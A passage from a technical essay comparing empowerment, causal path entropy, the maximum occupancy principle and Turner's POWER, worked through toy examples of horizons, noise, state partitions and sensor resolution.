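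When the switch is disconnected, the light the agent sees after the coin toss predicts the final state perfectly, and process empowerment counts that predictability in full. Some of the score on the Windy Bridge may therefore be noise, but probably not most of it, because the average score over all cells falls as the wind increases.

Directed information is the only version of empowerment in the table that gets both switches right. Salge and colleagues credit its use here to Capdepuy, who in 2010 gave an example in which feedback increases empowerment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) also treats directed information as the right starting point because it is more general. Most published calculations have used the open-loop version, which is simpler and has a long-established theory. In a noisy world, their figures can be well below what the agent could control.

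### When randomness is worth having

Noise can have value even though it is not itself an option. Average best value gives the dice and the dead levers the same score, 0.5, but the two differ in which goals they can satisfy. Suppose there are 16 goals, each satisfied by a different one of the 16 outcomes. The dead levers always produce the same outcome, so they satisfy one goal every time and the other 15 never. The dice satisfy each goal one time in 16. The average over goals is 1/16 for both panels, but someone who wanted every goal to have some chance would choose the dice.

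Randomness also helps against an opponent who tries to predict what the agent will do. A mouse that always runs the same way round an obstacle is easier to ambush than one that varies its route. This randomness comes from the mouse's own choices, so it doesn't require a noisy environment, and it helps only if the opponent can learn. The simulated cat in the maximum occupancy experiments chased the mouse by a fixed rule, so varying its route gave the mouse no such advantage.

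Random errors in an agent's own calculations can be useful too. Salge and colleagues had agents rearrange blocks in a three-dimensional world inspired by Minecraft. To save time, each agent estimated its empowerment from a random sample of action sequences, which made its decisions partly random. As a result, agents facing the same difficulties adapted in different ways, and the randomness sometimes helped.

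Something that is noise to one agent may be a choice made by another. The pet's movements are unpredictable to its owner, but a real pet would be deciding where to go. The owner may have good reason to value that freedom, though it belongs to the pet. Calculating the pet's own empowerment would measure it and distinguish the pet from a rolling die.

Noise is most valuable when the agent can reject the result. Suppose the operator at the dice panel sees the result of a roll and can cancel it in favour of one fixed alternative. The average best value rises from 0.5 to 2/3, since the operator takes the better of two outcomes, and closed-loop empowerment rises from 0 to 1 bit. The number of outcomes on the dice doesn't affect either figure unless the operator can also roll again. With unlimited free rolls, the operator can wait for the best of the 16 outcomes, which takes 16 rolls on average.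 The panel's average best value is then 16/17, or 0.94, compared with 0.80 for the working levers, and its closed-loop empowerment approaches 4 bits. With time for only one roll and no way to cancel it, the panel's average best value is 0.5 again.

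## How far ahead the measure looks

An option that takes time to reach counts only if the measure covers enough time to include it. Each measure has a parameter that controls this: a duration τ for causal path entropy, a number of steps for n-step empowerment, and a discount factor γ for both the maximum occupancy principle and POWER. Changing the parameter can reverse the ranking of two positions.

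### A hub and a corridor

Suppose an agent starts either in a hub or in a corridor. The hub has four exits, each leading straight to its own dead end. The corridor has only one way forward at first, then opens onto sixteen exits, each leading to its own dead end. An agent in a dead end stays there.

With a horizon of one step, the hub scores 2 bits and the corridor scores 0. With a horizon of two steps, the hub still scores 2 bits but the corridor scores 4. Path entropy (with the agent picking exits at random) and empowerment both give these scores, because there is no noise and every path has its own endpoint. The score can jump when the horizon grows by a single step. If the agent had to walk ten steps before the corridor opened out, the corridor would score 0 bits at every horizon up to ten steps and 4 bits from eleven steps on.

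A discount factor makes the change gradual, but the point at which the corridor overtakes the hub depends on what the agent is discounting.

| What the agent discounts | Hub | Corridor | Corridor is ahead when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action entropy, in bits | 2 | 4γ | γ > 0.50 |
| Rewards at every step (POWER) | 0.80 | 0.50(1 − γ) + 0.94γ | γ > 0.68 |
| One reward, on reaching a dead end | 0.80γ | 0.94γ² | γ > 0.85 |

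The first row uses the maximum occupancy score, assuming that the agent has one action for each way forward and only one action in a dead end. The other two rows use independent uniform rewards. Sixteen exits provide twice as many bits as four, but they raise the average best reward only from 0.80 to 0.94. The agent must therefore be more patient to prefer the corridor when the score is in units of reward. It must be most patient in the third row, where it earns nothing on the way.

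Turner gives a general formula for such delays. If an agent must take ℓ steps with no choice, and rewards are independent with the same distribution, its POWER is (1 − γ^ℓ) times the mean reward plus γ^ℓ times the POWER of the state at the far end. With γ = 0.9, the corridor has higher POWER than the hub if it opens out after three steps, but not if it opens out after four. With γ = 0.99, the corridor has higher POWER if it opens out within 38 steps.

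Short horizons have the same effect in the grid worlds used to study empowerment. Salge and colleagues point out that one-step empowerment depends only on the walls right beside the agent, so an agent locked in a small room can score as high as one in an open field. At five steps, scores in their ten-by-ten maze range from 3.46 bits, or 11 reachable cells, to 5.52 bits, or about 46 cells. A pushable box raises empowerment only where the agent could reach it within the horizon, so empowerment gives an agent farther away no reason to approach the box.

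### Influence fades while path entropy grows

In a noisy world, the measures differ more as the horizon gets longer. Suppose an agent sets a sign to red or green and then leaves it alone. At each later step, a fault switches its colour with probability 0.1. After n steps, the sign shows the colour the agent didn't choose with probability (1 − 0.8^n)/2, which is 0.446 when n = 10.

If the agent picks the first colour by coin toss, the path entropy starts at 1 bit. Each step then adds 0.469 bits, the entropy of an event with probability 0.1. For the last column of the table, the two colours have independent uniform rewards and the agent receives only the reward for the final colour.

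| Steps after the choice | Path entropy | Empowerment over the final colour | Average best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 0.531 | 0.633 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 0.320 | 0.607 |
| 5 | 3.34 | 0.079 | 0.555 |
| 10 | 5.69 | 0.008 | 0.518 |

After ten steps, path entropy is nearly six times its starting value, although the agent has almost no influence over what the sign shows. Empowerment falls toward 0 bits and average optimal value toward 0.5, the scores of an agent with no choice. Each step multiplies the benefit of choosing by 0.8, and eventually multiplies the information by about 0.8², or 0.64. At ten steps the agent keeps 11% of the original benefit but less than 1% of the original bit.

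The result also depends on which colours the measure includes. Empowerment over the whole sequence of colours stays at 1 bit forever, since the first colour reveals the agent's choice.

Agents usually keep acting, however. Suppose the agent can look at the sign before each step and change it if it is the wrong colour. The final colour then depends on the agent's last correction rather than its first choice, so it is the one the agent wants with probability 0.9, however long the horizon. The agent's influence over the final colour stays at 0.531 bits and the average best value at 0.633, the same as for a single step.

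This works only if the agent looks at the sign. If it must plan all its changes in advance, each plan either reverses the colour overall or leaves it as it was, and with ten chances of a fault, the final colour depends on that choice as weakly as before. Open-loop empowerment over the final colour is therefore still 0.008 bits.

If the agent keeps controlling the sign, the first choice contributes 1 bit of directed information and each of the ten later steps contributes 0.531 bits, for a total of 6.31 bits over the whole path. If it chooses every colour by tossing a coin, the path entropy is 11 bits, and the remaining 4.69 bits are noise. Each further step then adds 0.531 bits of control and 0.469 bits of noise, whereas for the agent that left the sign alone, each further step added only noise.

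In the sign example, closed-loop empowerment over the final colour is more than sixty times the open-loop figure with a horizon of just ten steps. In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected that allowing feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and would require much more computation. This is reasonable when the horizon is short or the noise is slight.

### When every state can reach every other

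In a deterministic world, a very long horizon can give every position the same empowerment. In Salge and colleagues' maze of 100 cells, an agent with 100 steps can reach any cell from any other, so its empowerment is log2 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere. An agent looking for the most empowered cell would have no reason to move. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after all-knowing, all-powerful beings who find no place better than another and have to act through avatars with limited powers. They conclude that empowerment is informative only when the agent's senses and actions are limited, and say that how to choose those limits is an open research question.

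This flattening requires that the world be deterministic, that every state be reachable from every other, and that the agent be able to be in any state at exactly step n. If the agent can stay where it is, as in the maze, the last condition holds once n is at least the greatest distance between any two states.

If an agent has to keep moving, its empowerment may never settle as the number of moves n grows. Suppose someone repairs the worn button in the lift and removes button B. A passenger who starts in the lobby is on one of the two upper floors after an odd number of moves and back in the lobby after an even number. The lobby's empowerment is therefore 1 bit for odd n and 0 for even n. One of Turner's three counterexamples to empowerment is an environment with the same problem.

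POWER does settle. With independent uniform rewards, the two kinds of floor in this lift score

POWER(lobby) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

POWER(upper floor) = (1/2 + 2γ/3)/(1 + γ).

As γ approaches 0, the lobby's score approaches 0.667 and an upper floor's approaches 0.5. At γ = 0.9 the scores are 0.588 and 0.579, and as γ approaches 1 both approach 0.583. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. Turner extends this to any finite environment in which every state has some chance of eventually reaching every other, and shows that POWER becomes the same in every state as γ approaches 1, even if transitions are random. This happens because an agent that cares about the distant future as much as the near future loses a negligible share of its total reward while getting to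 the states it prefers.

Only irreversible losses still matter in this limit. If an agent in state s can reach s' with certainty, s' can't have more POWER than s. In a deterministic environment, s' has less POWER exactly when going there permanently rules out some long-run pattern of states that is uniquely best for some goal. In the original lift, the lobby and both upper floors have equal POWER in the limit, but the jammed basement has less.

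This holds only if the outcome of each action is certain. Suppose instead that every action in s leads with equal probability to a state with high POWER or a state with low POWER. The POWER of s is then halfway between theirs, so an agent that lands in the high-POWER state gains POWER by moving.

POWER flattens partly because of how Turner and colleagues normalise it. Without the factor (1 − γ)/γ, the lobby's average optimal value exceeds an upper floor's by γ/(6(1 + γ)), which approaches 1/12 as γ approaches 1, so an agent that compared total values would still prefer the lobby. In POWER this difference shrinks towards zero because the total is expressed as an average per step, and a fixed advantage adds less to that average as the future gets longer.

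Path entropy behaves like the unnormalised total. If two agents act randomly from different starting states in the same connected world, they usually follow the same statistical pattern eventually, so each further step adds the same entropy for both. The difference between their path entropies then settles at a constant while both totals keep growing. Dividing by the number of steps would shrink that difference towards zero here too.

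The measures disagree more about states that can't reach one another. Suppose one room has sixteen exits to dead ends, and another has no exits, only a light switch that works every time. The exits add 4 bits to the path entropy once, while the switch adds 1 bit at every step, so the second room has the higher path entropy from the fifth step on. It would pass a room with a million exits at the twentieth step. With discounted action entropy, the room with the switch scores higher than the one with sixteen exits whenever γ is above 0.75.

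Endpoint empowerment gives the room with the exits 4 bits and the room with the switch 1 bit at every horizon. With independent uniform rewards, POWER is 0.94 for the first room and 0.67 for the second at every γ. At long horizons, path entropy mainly measures how much variety an agent can keep producing, while the other two measure how many different situations it can bring about. Someone choosing a room permanently might care about both, but most people would hesitate to choose the room with the light switch over the one with sixteen possible destinations.

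### Is empowerment's horizon arbitrary?

Turner objects in an appendix to the thesis that empowerment requires choosing an arbitrary number of steps and ignores the agent's discount factor. The example of the lift without a basement shows one consequence. Turner's other two counterexamples are environments whose starting states have equal empowerment at every horizon, although one environment gives the agent more control over its path.

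For example, a traveller chooses one of two places to have lunch and then settles permanently in one of two towns. In the first region, each lunch stop has a road to only one town, and the two stops lead to different towns. In the second, both lunch stops have roads to both towns. Empowerment is 1 bit for the lunch stop and 1 bit for the town in both regions. But a traveller can always have both their favourite lunch stop and their favourite town in the second region, while in the first they can do so only if a road connects the two. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is 0.617 in the first region and 0.667 in the second.

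Another result in the thesis shows how the two measures treat time. Let k_t be the number of states the agent could be in at step t, and let M(k) be the average best of k rewards, which is k/(k + 1) for uniform rewards. In a deterministic environment, suppose that all the states the agent could be in at each step lead to the same next states, or that all of them are dead ends. Then

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t−1) M(k_t),

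where the sum runs over all future steps. POWER is therefore a weighted average over the whole future, whereas endpoint empowerment is log2 k_n for a single step n. The second region meets the condition. The first does not, because the lunch stops lead to different towns, and in such cases the formula gives only an upper limit on POWER.

Turner suggests that empowerment could be fixed by measuring the capacity of the channel from actions to the paths that stationary policies produce. A stationary policy always uses the same rule in the same state. If the policies are also deterministic, this change fixes both examples. The first region scores 1 bit and the second scores 2 bits. From the lobby of the lift without a basement, the only such policies are "always press 1" and "always press 2", so the score is 1 bit for every n. If the passenger could choose a different button on each trip up,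 every trip would add another bit and the score would grow without limit.

The adjusted measure still does not account for delay. If n is above a thousand, sixteen exits at the end of a thousand-step corridor score as much as sixteen exits beside the agent. Turner prefers POWER because it is based on optimal value, which is a reason to judge options by goals but has no bearing on horizons.

POWER also depends on a choice, that of γ. The hub has more POWER than the corridor when γ is below 0.68 and less when it is above, so someone who doesn't know the agent's γ can't rank them. But γ has an advantage over n, which a modeller has to pick separately, because the problem often already includes γ to describe how much the agent cares about later rewards.

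Turner also states that once γ is close enough to 1, the ranking of states by POWER stops changing. The proof relies on the continuity of POWER, but continuity alone wouldn't prevent two states from swapping places endlessly as γ approaches 1. With independent uniform rewards in a finite environment, though, POWER is a ratio of polynomials in γ on each of finitely many intervals, so two states can swap only finitely many times. Empowerment in the lift never settles on a final ranking, because the lobby and the upper floors swap places with every extra step of lookahead.

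Empowerment can also have a discount factor, γ, so that options that arrive later count for less. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) describes a 2019 equation by Felix Leibfried and colleagues that combines empowerment with reward. When the weight on reward is zero, a state's value is the information that the next action carries about the next state, plus γ times the next state's value.

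This version adds up information at every step, so it also favours repeated choices, as path entropy does. It ranks the light switch above the sixteen exits when γ is above 0.75, as does discounted action entropy. Unlike action entropy, it does not score higher for noise or for buttons that do nothing.

### Separate periods for acting, waiting and observing

A single number of steps hides several choices. An agent may act for only part of the period, and the measure may cover one later state or many. Tiomkin and colleagues separate these choices in what they call generalised empowerment:

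C = max I(X_(Ta+ΔT), …, X_Te; A_0, …, A_(Ta−1) | x_0),

where x_0 is the present state and the maximum is over probability distributions for the actions. The agent acts for Ta steps, waits for ΔT steps, and then observes every state up to step Te. In the sign example, the agent acts once. If observation starts immediately, its influence is 1 bit, but if the only observation comes ten steps later, its influence is 0.008 bits.

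Tiomkin and colleagues compare three members of this family:

- Ordinary empowerment has the agent act throughout the period and observes only the final state.
- "Kicked" causal entropic forcing has the agent act once, at the start, and observes the whole path that follows.
- The control Lyapunov exponents measure how fast the effect of one initial action grows over a long period, looking only at the end. Ordinary Lyapunov exponents measure how fast any small disturbance to a system grows. The control version considers only disturbances that the agent can produce.

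The kicked version differs from the causal path entropy of 2013 because it discards future variation that the agent doesn't control. An agent that maximises it therefore goes where a single push changes the path most, not where the path is most unpredictable. This prevents noise from raising the score, but it also means that the family includes a variant of path entropy instead of the original.

For weak actions, each member of the family corresponds to a different block of the same sensitivity matrix, and the water-filling method gives the capacity of each. Tiomkin and colleagues ran their pendulum test on all three with a half-second horizon. The agent took about 13 seconds to bring the pendulum upright with ordinary empowerment and about 10 with each of the other two, and it kept the pendulum upright in all three cases.

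These times come from one run of each version, so they are weak evidence that either alternative is better than ordinary empowerment. More importantly, a measure covering half a second guided behaviour that took twenty times as long. The agent didn't need to foresee the whole swing because the score tended to rise along the way to the top, where small pushes have large effects. Tiomkin and colleagues note that the scores look much like the values an engineer would calculate from a reward for reaching the top. They also checked that the empowerment score converges as they divide the half-second into finer steps, so the horizon in a continuous system is a length of time rather than a number of steps.

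A short horizon isn't always reliable. In the hub-and-corridor example, the one-step scores lead to the wrong choice for an agent that wants the most options two steps later, and recalculating them wouldn't help once it had entered one of the hub's dead ends.

Wissner-Gross and Freer give a rule for choosing the horizon, τ, for causal entropic forces. Their four systems produced interesting behaviour when τ was longer than the characteristic time of the system's own motion. For the cart and pole, this is the time the pole would take to swing through a semicircle under gravity. A one-metre pendulum takes about a second to swing from one side to the other in a small arc, and longer in a large one, so a horizon of half a second would be too short for it. The rule need not apply to the measures that Tiomkin and colleagues used, because sensitivity to a push can vary from place to place even over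 a very short time.

The rule sets only a lower limit on the horizon. For empowerment in a world like the maze, there is also an upper limit, because the scores become equal once the agent can reach every cell within the horizon.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* allows still more freedom because, as Lucas and Precup explain, it defines empowerment with one window of time for the actions and another for the observations. The definition uses a generalised form of directed information, so it also covers agents that respond to what they see, whereas Tiomkin and colleagues' agents fix their action sequences in advance. For the sign, a modeller could measure how much the agent's choices in the first hour affect the colours in the tenth, even if the agent keeps correcting the sign in between.

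## How finely outcomes are told apart

Calculating any of the three measures first requires deciding which situations count as different states. For example, a café with its lights on and the same café with its lights off could be two states or one. A partition is a division of all possible situations into states, and coarse-graining is treating several distinguishable states as one. Changing the partition affects each measure differently.

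### Splitting each outcome into eight

Suppose each of the four working levers produces a token of a different shape, and the tokens come in eight colours. On one panel, the colour is random, with all eight equally likely. On another, each lever has eight positions, which let the operator choose the colour as well as the shape. Rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution. Either each combination of shape and colour has its own reward, or the reward depends only on shape.

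| Measure | No colours | Chance picks the colour | Operator picks the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome entropy, in bits | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Average best value, a reward for every combination | 0.80 | 0.605 | 0.970 |
| Average best value, rewards ignore colour | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Outcome entropy rises to 5 bits on both panels because there are now 32 equally likely outcomes, but empowerment also depends on who or what picks the colour. A colour picked by chance adds 3 bits to the uncertainty about the outcome, but the same 3 bits remain once the lever is known, so they cancel and empowerment does not change. If the operator picks the colour, no uncertainty remains once the operator's choices are known, so empowerment rises by 3 bits.

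When every combination has its own reward and chance picks the colour, the operator can only choose among four averages of eight rewards each. These averages stay close to 0.5, and the best of the four is about 0.605. With a hundred colours, the best would be about 0.53. The operator controls the shape as well as before, but the goals now depend largely on the colour, which the operator doesn't control. An operator who also picks the colour gets the best of 32 rewards, which averages 32/33.

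Average optimal value can also give little weight to differences that matter only slightly. If the colour never changes a token's reward by more than 0.01, the score stays within 0.01 of 0.80 on both panels. Path entropy and empowerment have no such setting, so two shades of green that the agent can tell apart add as much to the count as two different cities.

### The data-processing inequality

Empowerment can never rise when someone merges states. This follows from a standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let A be the action, S the detailed state, and T a coarser description that depends only on S. The proof has four steps:

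1. The information that A carries about S and T together is I(A;S) + I(A;T|S).
2. The second term is zero, because S already fixes T.
3. The same total can also be written as I(A;T) + I(A;S|T).
4. Information is never negative, so I(A;T) is at most I(A;S).

This is true for every way of choosing actions, so it is also true of the capacity. It is true for noisy sensors too, as long as their error doesn't depend on the action.

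Merging outcomes into groups loses no information about the action when I(A;S|T) is zero, meaning that once the group is known, the exact outcome adds nothing more about the action. This holds for colours picked by chance, but ignoring colours picked by the operator loses 3 bits.

Mutual information is a relative entropy, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and coarse-graining never increases a relative entropy. *Lower bounds on dissipation upon coarse graining* (2008) applies this to physical processes, where recording a process's path in less detail can lower the estimate of its irreversibility but cannot raise it.

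Merging states can't raise ordinary entropy either, but it can raise or lower average optimal value. If colours no longer have separate rewards, this value rises from 0.605 to 0.80 on one panel and falls from 0.970 to 0.80 on the other.

### Merging states can change a ranking

Lower scores do harm mainly because they don't all fall together. In a hypothetical example, someone in each of two warehouses, East and West, moves a parcel to one of four shelves at random every night. Over ten nights, the path entropy is 20 bits in both warehouses.

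Suppose the log records only which room the parcel is in. East's four shelves are in four different rooms, while West's are all in one room. The entropy of the logged path is still 20 bits in East, but it is zero in West. Suppose instead that the log records only the height of the shelf, and that East's shelves are all at one height while West's are at four. The ranking is then reversed, although the parcels' movements have not changed.

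For a path with uniform noise, the reason is an identity:

H(coarse path) = H(detailed path) − H(detailed path | coarse path).

The first term on the right is the same everywhere, so two places can differ only in the second term, which is the noise that the coarse description hides. An agent that maximised coarse path entropy would therefore go wherever the log recorded the most noise.

Nobody controls the parcels, so empowerment is zero in both warehouses under any partition. If a clerk chose the shelves, one-night empowerment over shelves would be 2 bits in both warehouses, but over rooms it would be 2 bits in East and zero in West. So merging outcomes can also change how positions rank by empowerment, but only by hiding differences that the agent controls.

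The warehouses also illustrate Kappen's exception for systems with unobserved variables. The step-by-step sum behind the objection requires each step to depend only on the state just before it. If part of the system is hidden, the visible part also depends on its own past, and the sum no longer applies. In the tool puzzle, for example, suppose only the disc in the tube is visible. Its path has no entropy while it is stuck. Once it is free, the large disc can bump into it and pass on some of its own random motion, so the entropy of the visible path rises even though the random pushes on the large disc have not changed.

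Kappen suggested that hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the particle in the box or the pole. Even for the puzzles, this conflicts with the published account. Wissner-Gross and Freer count variety in all the moving parts. The heat that jostles those parts is hidden, but it leaves no memory because each push is independent of the last. Anyone basing a version of the theory on hidden variables would have to choose which variables are hidden, as well as the horizon and the strength of the force.

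### Paths in continuous time

A continuous system has no finest partition. Suppose a particle moves randomly along a line for one second, and the variance of its displacement grows by 1 square metre per second. If a modeller divides the second into steps of length Δt, each step has an entropy of ½ log2(2πe Δt) bits.

| Length of step | Number of steps | Entropy per step | Path entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
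| 1 s | 1 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| 0.1 s | 10 | 0.39 | 3.86 |
| 0.01 s | 100 | −1.27 | −127 |
| 0.001 s | 1,000 | −2.94 | −2,936 |

The figures can be negative because the entropy of a continuous quantity measures its spread relative to a unit of length, and it falls below zero when the spread is much narrower than one unit. Measuring in centimetres would add 6.64 bits to every step, but this shift is the same everywhere, so it wouldn't create a force.

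An uneven change of scale would change the force on the particle. Suppose someone records the logarithm of the particle's distance from a wall instead of the distance itself. The same small jolt changes the logarithm four times as much at 1 metre as at 4 metres, so each step has about 2 bits more entropy at 1 metre. The particle would then be pushed towards the wall purely because of how someone chose to record its position. Mutual information doesn't have this problem, because a change of scale shifts both of its terms by the same amount.

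The relative entropy that Kappen considers instead requires a reference process with the same noise as the system but a different predictable motion. If f is the system's predictable motion, g is the reference's and ν is the strength of the noise, then in one dimension the relative entropy is

K = ½ E[∫ (f − g)²/ν dt].

The relative entropy K is finite, but it depends on g. Suppose a spring pulls the particle towards zero, so that f(x) = −x, and the horizon is short. If the reference particle wanders freely (g = 0), K is lowest at x = 0. If a steady wind pushes the reference particle to the right (g = 1), K is lowest at x = −1. If the reference particle has the same spring, K is zero everywhere. When the reference treats all paths alike, lower relative entropy means greater variety, so a force that favours variety would push the particle towards lower K. These three references would therefore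 produce three different forces on the same particle. A modeller who wants to use path entropy in continuous time has to justify the choice of reference.

### Sensor error and resolution

Continuous empowerment needs a limit on what the agent can distinguish, though it doesn't need a reference process. Salge and colleagues point out that a deterministic simulation has no natural noise, so every action sequence may produce a different reading, even if only in the last decimal place. Empowerment can then be as large as the logarithm of the number of sequences, which is meaningless as a score.

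One remedy is to round the readings, but this can create differences in empowerment where there are none. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves along a line 0.2 units at a time. If a modeller rounds positions to whole numbers, the agent can reach "1" or "2" from 1.5, but only "1" from 1.0. It then appears to have 1 bit of empowerment at 1.5 and none at 1.0, although the line is the same everywhere. If the agent's own sensor rounded this way, the difference would be real.

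Bin size also affects the score. Wide bins hide real differences between outcomes. With narrow bins and few samples, each action may seem to have its own outcome, and every position then gets the highest possible score.

The other remedy is to assume that the sensor makes small random errors. Tiomkin and colleagues note that this observation noise determines how finely final states can be told apart. It also provides a common scale for comparing different positions. Random disturbances along the way can't provide that scale on their own, because an unstable position amplifies them as much as it amplifies the agent's pushes.

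For example, suppose a position multiplies both the pushes and the jostling by g, and the pushes and the sensor's error each have a variance of 1. Without jostling, raising g from 1 to 10 increases empowerment from 0.50 to 3.33 bits. If the jostling is as strong as the pushes, empowerment rises only from 0.29 to 0.50 bits. With the same jostling and a perfect sensor, it is 0.50 bits for both values of g. So the high score of an upright pendulum depends partly on the assumption that sensor error limits the agent more than random jostling does.

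How small the error is may not matter. *C-STEP* (2026), which applies empowerment to mobile robots, considers an agent whose actions fix a single real number exactly, then adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation ε. For small ε, the capacity is approximately

C = max h − ln(ε√(2πe)),

where h is the entropy of that number and the maximum is over the agent's ways of choosing actions. The second term is the same in every state, so a sharper sensor raises all the scores equally. *C-STEP* therefore drops this term and scores states by the first.

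This doesn't settle the question when positions differ in how many directions the agent can control. Suppose a robot can either slide along a 100-metre rail or move anywhere in a square with 5-metre sides.

| Standard deviation of sensor error | Rail | Square |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 7.9 bits | 7.2 bits |
| 1 cm | 11.2 bits | 13.8 bits |

A sensor ten times more precise adds 3.3 bits on the rail but 6.6 bits in the square, because it improves both of the square's coordinates. The rail scores higher with the worse sensor, but switching to the better one reverses the ranking. With a precise enough sensor, any square, however small, would score higher than a rail of any fixed length.

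### What the agent can sense

An agent's sensors can also leave out whole features of the world. Shah and colleagues represent the sensor as a matrix that selects the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. In the grid world, a pushable box raises empowerment only if the agent can sense it. Salge and colleagues show that empowerment around an immovable box is the same whether or not the agent can sense the box.

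*Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2024) uses the box to describe two kinds of information that don't count towards empowerment. Some of the agent's actions are unperceivable if it can push the box but can't see it, and some of what it senses is unactionable if it can see the box but can't push it.

Chen and Prokopenko also use the Ising model of a magnet to show how much a narrow sensor can affect the result. The model is a grid of atoms, each pointing up or down, which tend to line up with their neighbours. In their version, each atom is an agent that can flip or stay as it is. Its only sensor reads its local energy, which depends on how many of its four neighbours point the same way as it does. If most of the neighbours point one way, flipping reverses the sign of the energy, so the atom has 1 bit of empowerment. If two point up and two point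 down, the energy is zero whether or not the atom flips, so its empowerment is also zero.

When the neighbours are independent and random, they split evenly with probability 6/16, so average empowerment is 0.625 bits. As the tendency to line up gets stronger, even splits become rare and the average approaches 1 bit. Empowerment is highest when the atoms line up because of what the sensor measures. An atom that could sense its own direction would have 1 bit of empowerment however its neighbours were arranged.

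### Restricting the action sequences

Limiting an agent's actions has a similar effect to limiting its sensors, because empowerment can't exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences or of the number of possible sensor readings, whichever is smaller. If an agent considers only eight sequences, its empowerment is at most 3 bits, and a position with eight reachable cells can score as high as one with eight thousand.

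It then matters which eight sequences the agent keeps. Salge and colleagues observe that without noise, two sequences that end in neighbouring cells are worth as much as two that end far apart. A little noise makes neighbouring endpoints hard to tell apart, so the selection favours sequences with widely spread endpoints. They consider this an advantage of the shortcut, called impoverished empowerment, because the agent keeps a wider range of behaviours.

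An agent can instead try out action sequences at random and count the different states they reach. Salge and colleagues show that this count can be much too low when some states are hard to reach by chance. If a random sequence reaches state s with probability p(s), then m independent tries find approximately

Σ [1 − (1 − p(s))^m]

different states. Take two positions, each with ten reachable states. In the first, random sequences reach all ten equally often. In the second, they reach one state 91% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The true empowerment is 3.32 bits in both. Fifty tries find about 9.95 states in the first position but only about 4.6 in the second, which would give scores of about 3.3 and 2.2 bits. With 500 tries, the two scores are almost equal.

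The number of tries therefore works as a kind of resolution, separating states by how easily an agent acting at random would reach them. This brings the estimate closer to path entropy. Such an estimate may suit an animal with little time to think, but it undervalues a position whose best options require a precise sequence of moves.

### Who should choose the partition?

The natural starting point for empowerment is to tell outcomes apart by the agent's own senses. These come with the body, so a modeller doesn't have to choose them, and they prevent the rounding problem on the line. But new glasses raise a person's score without changing what that person can do to the world, so a difference in empowerment between two agents can partly reflect how well they see.

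Evolution could favour some senses over others on the same basis. Salge and colleagues describe a simulation by Klyubin and colleagues in which an agent moved about a grid with a chemical marker at its centre. A genetic algorithm chose the number and positions of the agent's sensors to maximise its empowerment, with a small penalty for each sensor. The most useful partition depended on where the agent started. Agents that started near the centre evolved sensors that showed their location in two dimensions, while those that started far away evolved sensors that showed only a heading.

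Another approach is to keep only the distinctions that affect control. Salge and colleagues note that an agent can group starting states in which its actions have the same effects without losing any empowerment. In the lift, the first and second floors can be grouped as starting states because L and B work identically on both. But they can't be grouped as outcomes, because if the passenger couldn't tell them apart on arrival, the lobby's one-step empowerment would fall from 0.322 bits to zero.

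Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, prove that agents trained to maximise empowerment can learn both kinds of grouping. Their agents predict which skill produced a later state and keep only the information that helps them predict it. Starting states get the same description if they offer the same futures, and later states do if every policy reaches them in the same proportion.

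The two groupings can disagree. For example, a door might be open half the time and locked otherwise. No policy changes how likely the agent is to end up beside the open door relative to the locked door, so the two states are equivalent as outcomes. They are still very different as starting states, because the agent can get through only when the door is open. A modeller who used one partition for both purposes would have to keep more distinctions than either purpose needs or lose some of the agent's options.

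Bastankhah and colleagues argue that a partition based on control is safer than one based on a particular reward, because the reward-based partition may discard features that another task would need. If every policy reaches certain outcomes in the same fixed proportions, merging them doesn't harm even an agent with a goal, provided the merged state gets the average of their rewards, weighted by those proportions. For example, the operator who can't choose a token's colour can treat each lever as having one average reward without losing anything.

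But we can't tell from control which of the remaining distinctions are important. Someone with eight pens can lay them out in 40,320 orders, a choice of 15.3 bits, while someone free to live in any of 200 countries has a choice of only 7.6 bits. Both have perfect control and can tell all their outcomes apart, so neither control nor the senses give a reason to count different orders of the pens as the same outcome. A list of goals could give one, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with the entropy of the goals a person might have.

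## Having options and using them

Someone with eight pens on a desk could arrange them in 40,320 orders. Empowerment counts all of these orders even if the person never moves a pen because, as Tiomkin and colleagues point out, it measures the variety of what an agent could do. The maximum occupancy principle, by contrast, counts only the variety that the agent's own policy will produce.

Having options and using them can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A caretaker works in a hallway with four storerooms. In the hallway, the caretaker can wait or enter any storeroom, so one-step empowerment is log2 5, or 2.32 bits. In a storeroom, the caretaker can only wait or go back, so it is 1 bit. The table shows the averages per step, in bits, for agents that start in the hallway.

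| Agent | Options available (one-step empowerment) | Options used (action entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises empowerment, one step ahead | 2.32 | 0 |
| Maximises empowerment, summed over a long future | 2.32 | 0 |
| Maximises occupancy, γ = 0.9 | 1.65 | 1.58 |
| Maximises occupancy, γ close to 0 | 1.51 | 1.51 |

Both empowerment agents stay in the hallway forever, because every storeroom has a lower score. The occupancy agents keep going in and out of the storerooms. Each kind of agent does best on its own measure, so we can't tell from either column which measure is right.

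Using options for the sake of it can look just as odd as never using them. Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe a "grand roulette" with a vast number of possible bets, which an occupancy-maximising gambler would play forever. They list similar paradoxes for rival theories but give none for empowerment. The caretaker who never leaves the hallway would be a comparable example for empowerment.

### The grid and the cart

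Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent in two of their simulated worlds. One was the arena of four rooms with food in the corners. Each room is five cells by five, and narrow openings join neighbouring rooms. The agent has nine moves, including standing still, and can store at most 100 units of energy. The 104 cells and 101 energy levels give 10,504 states.

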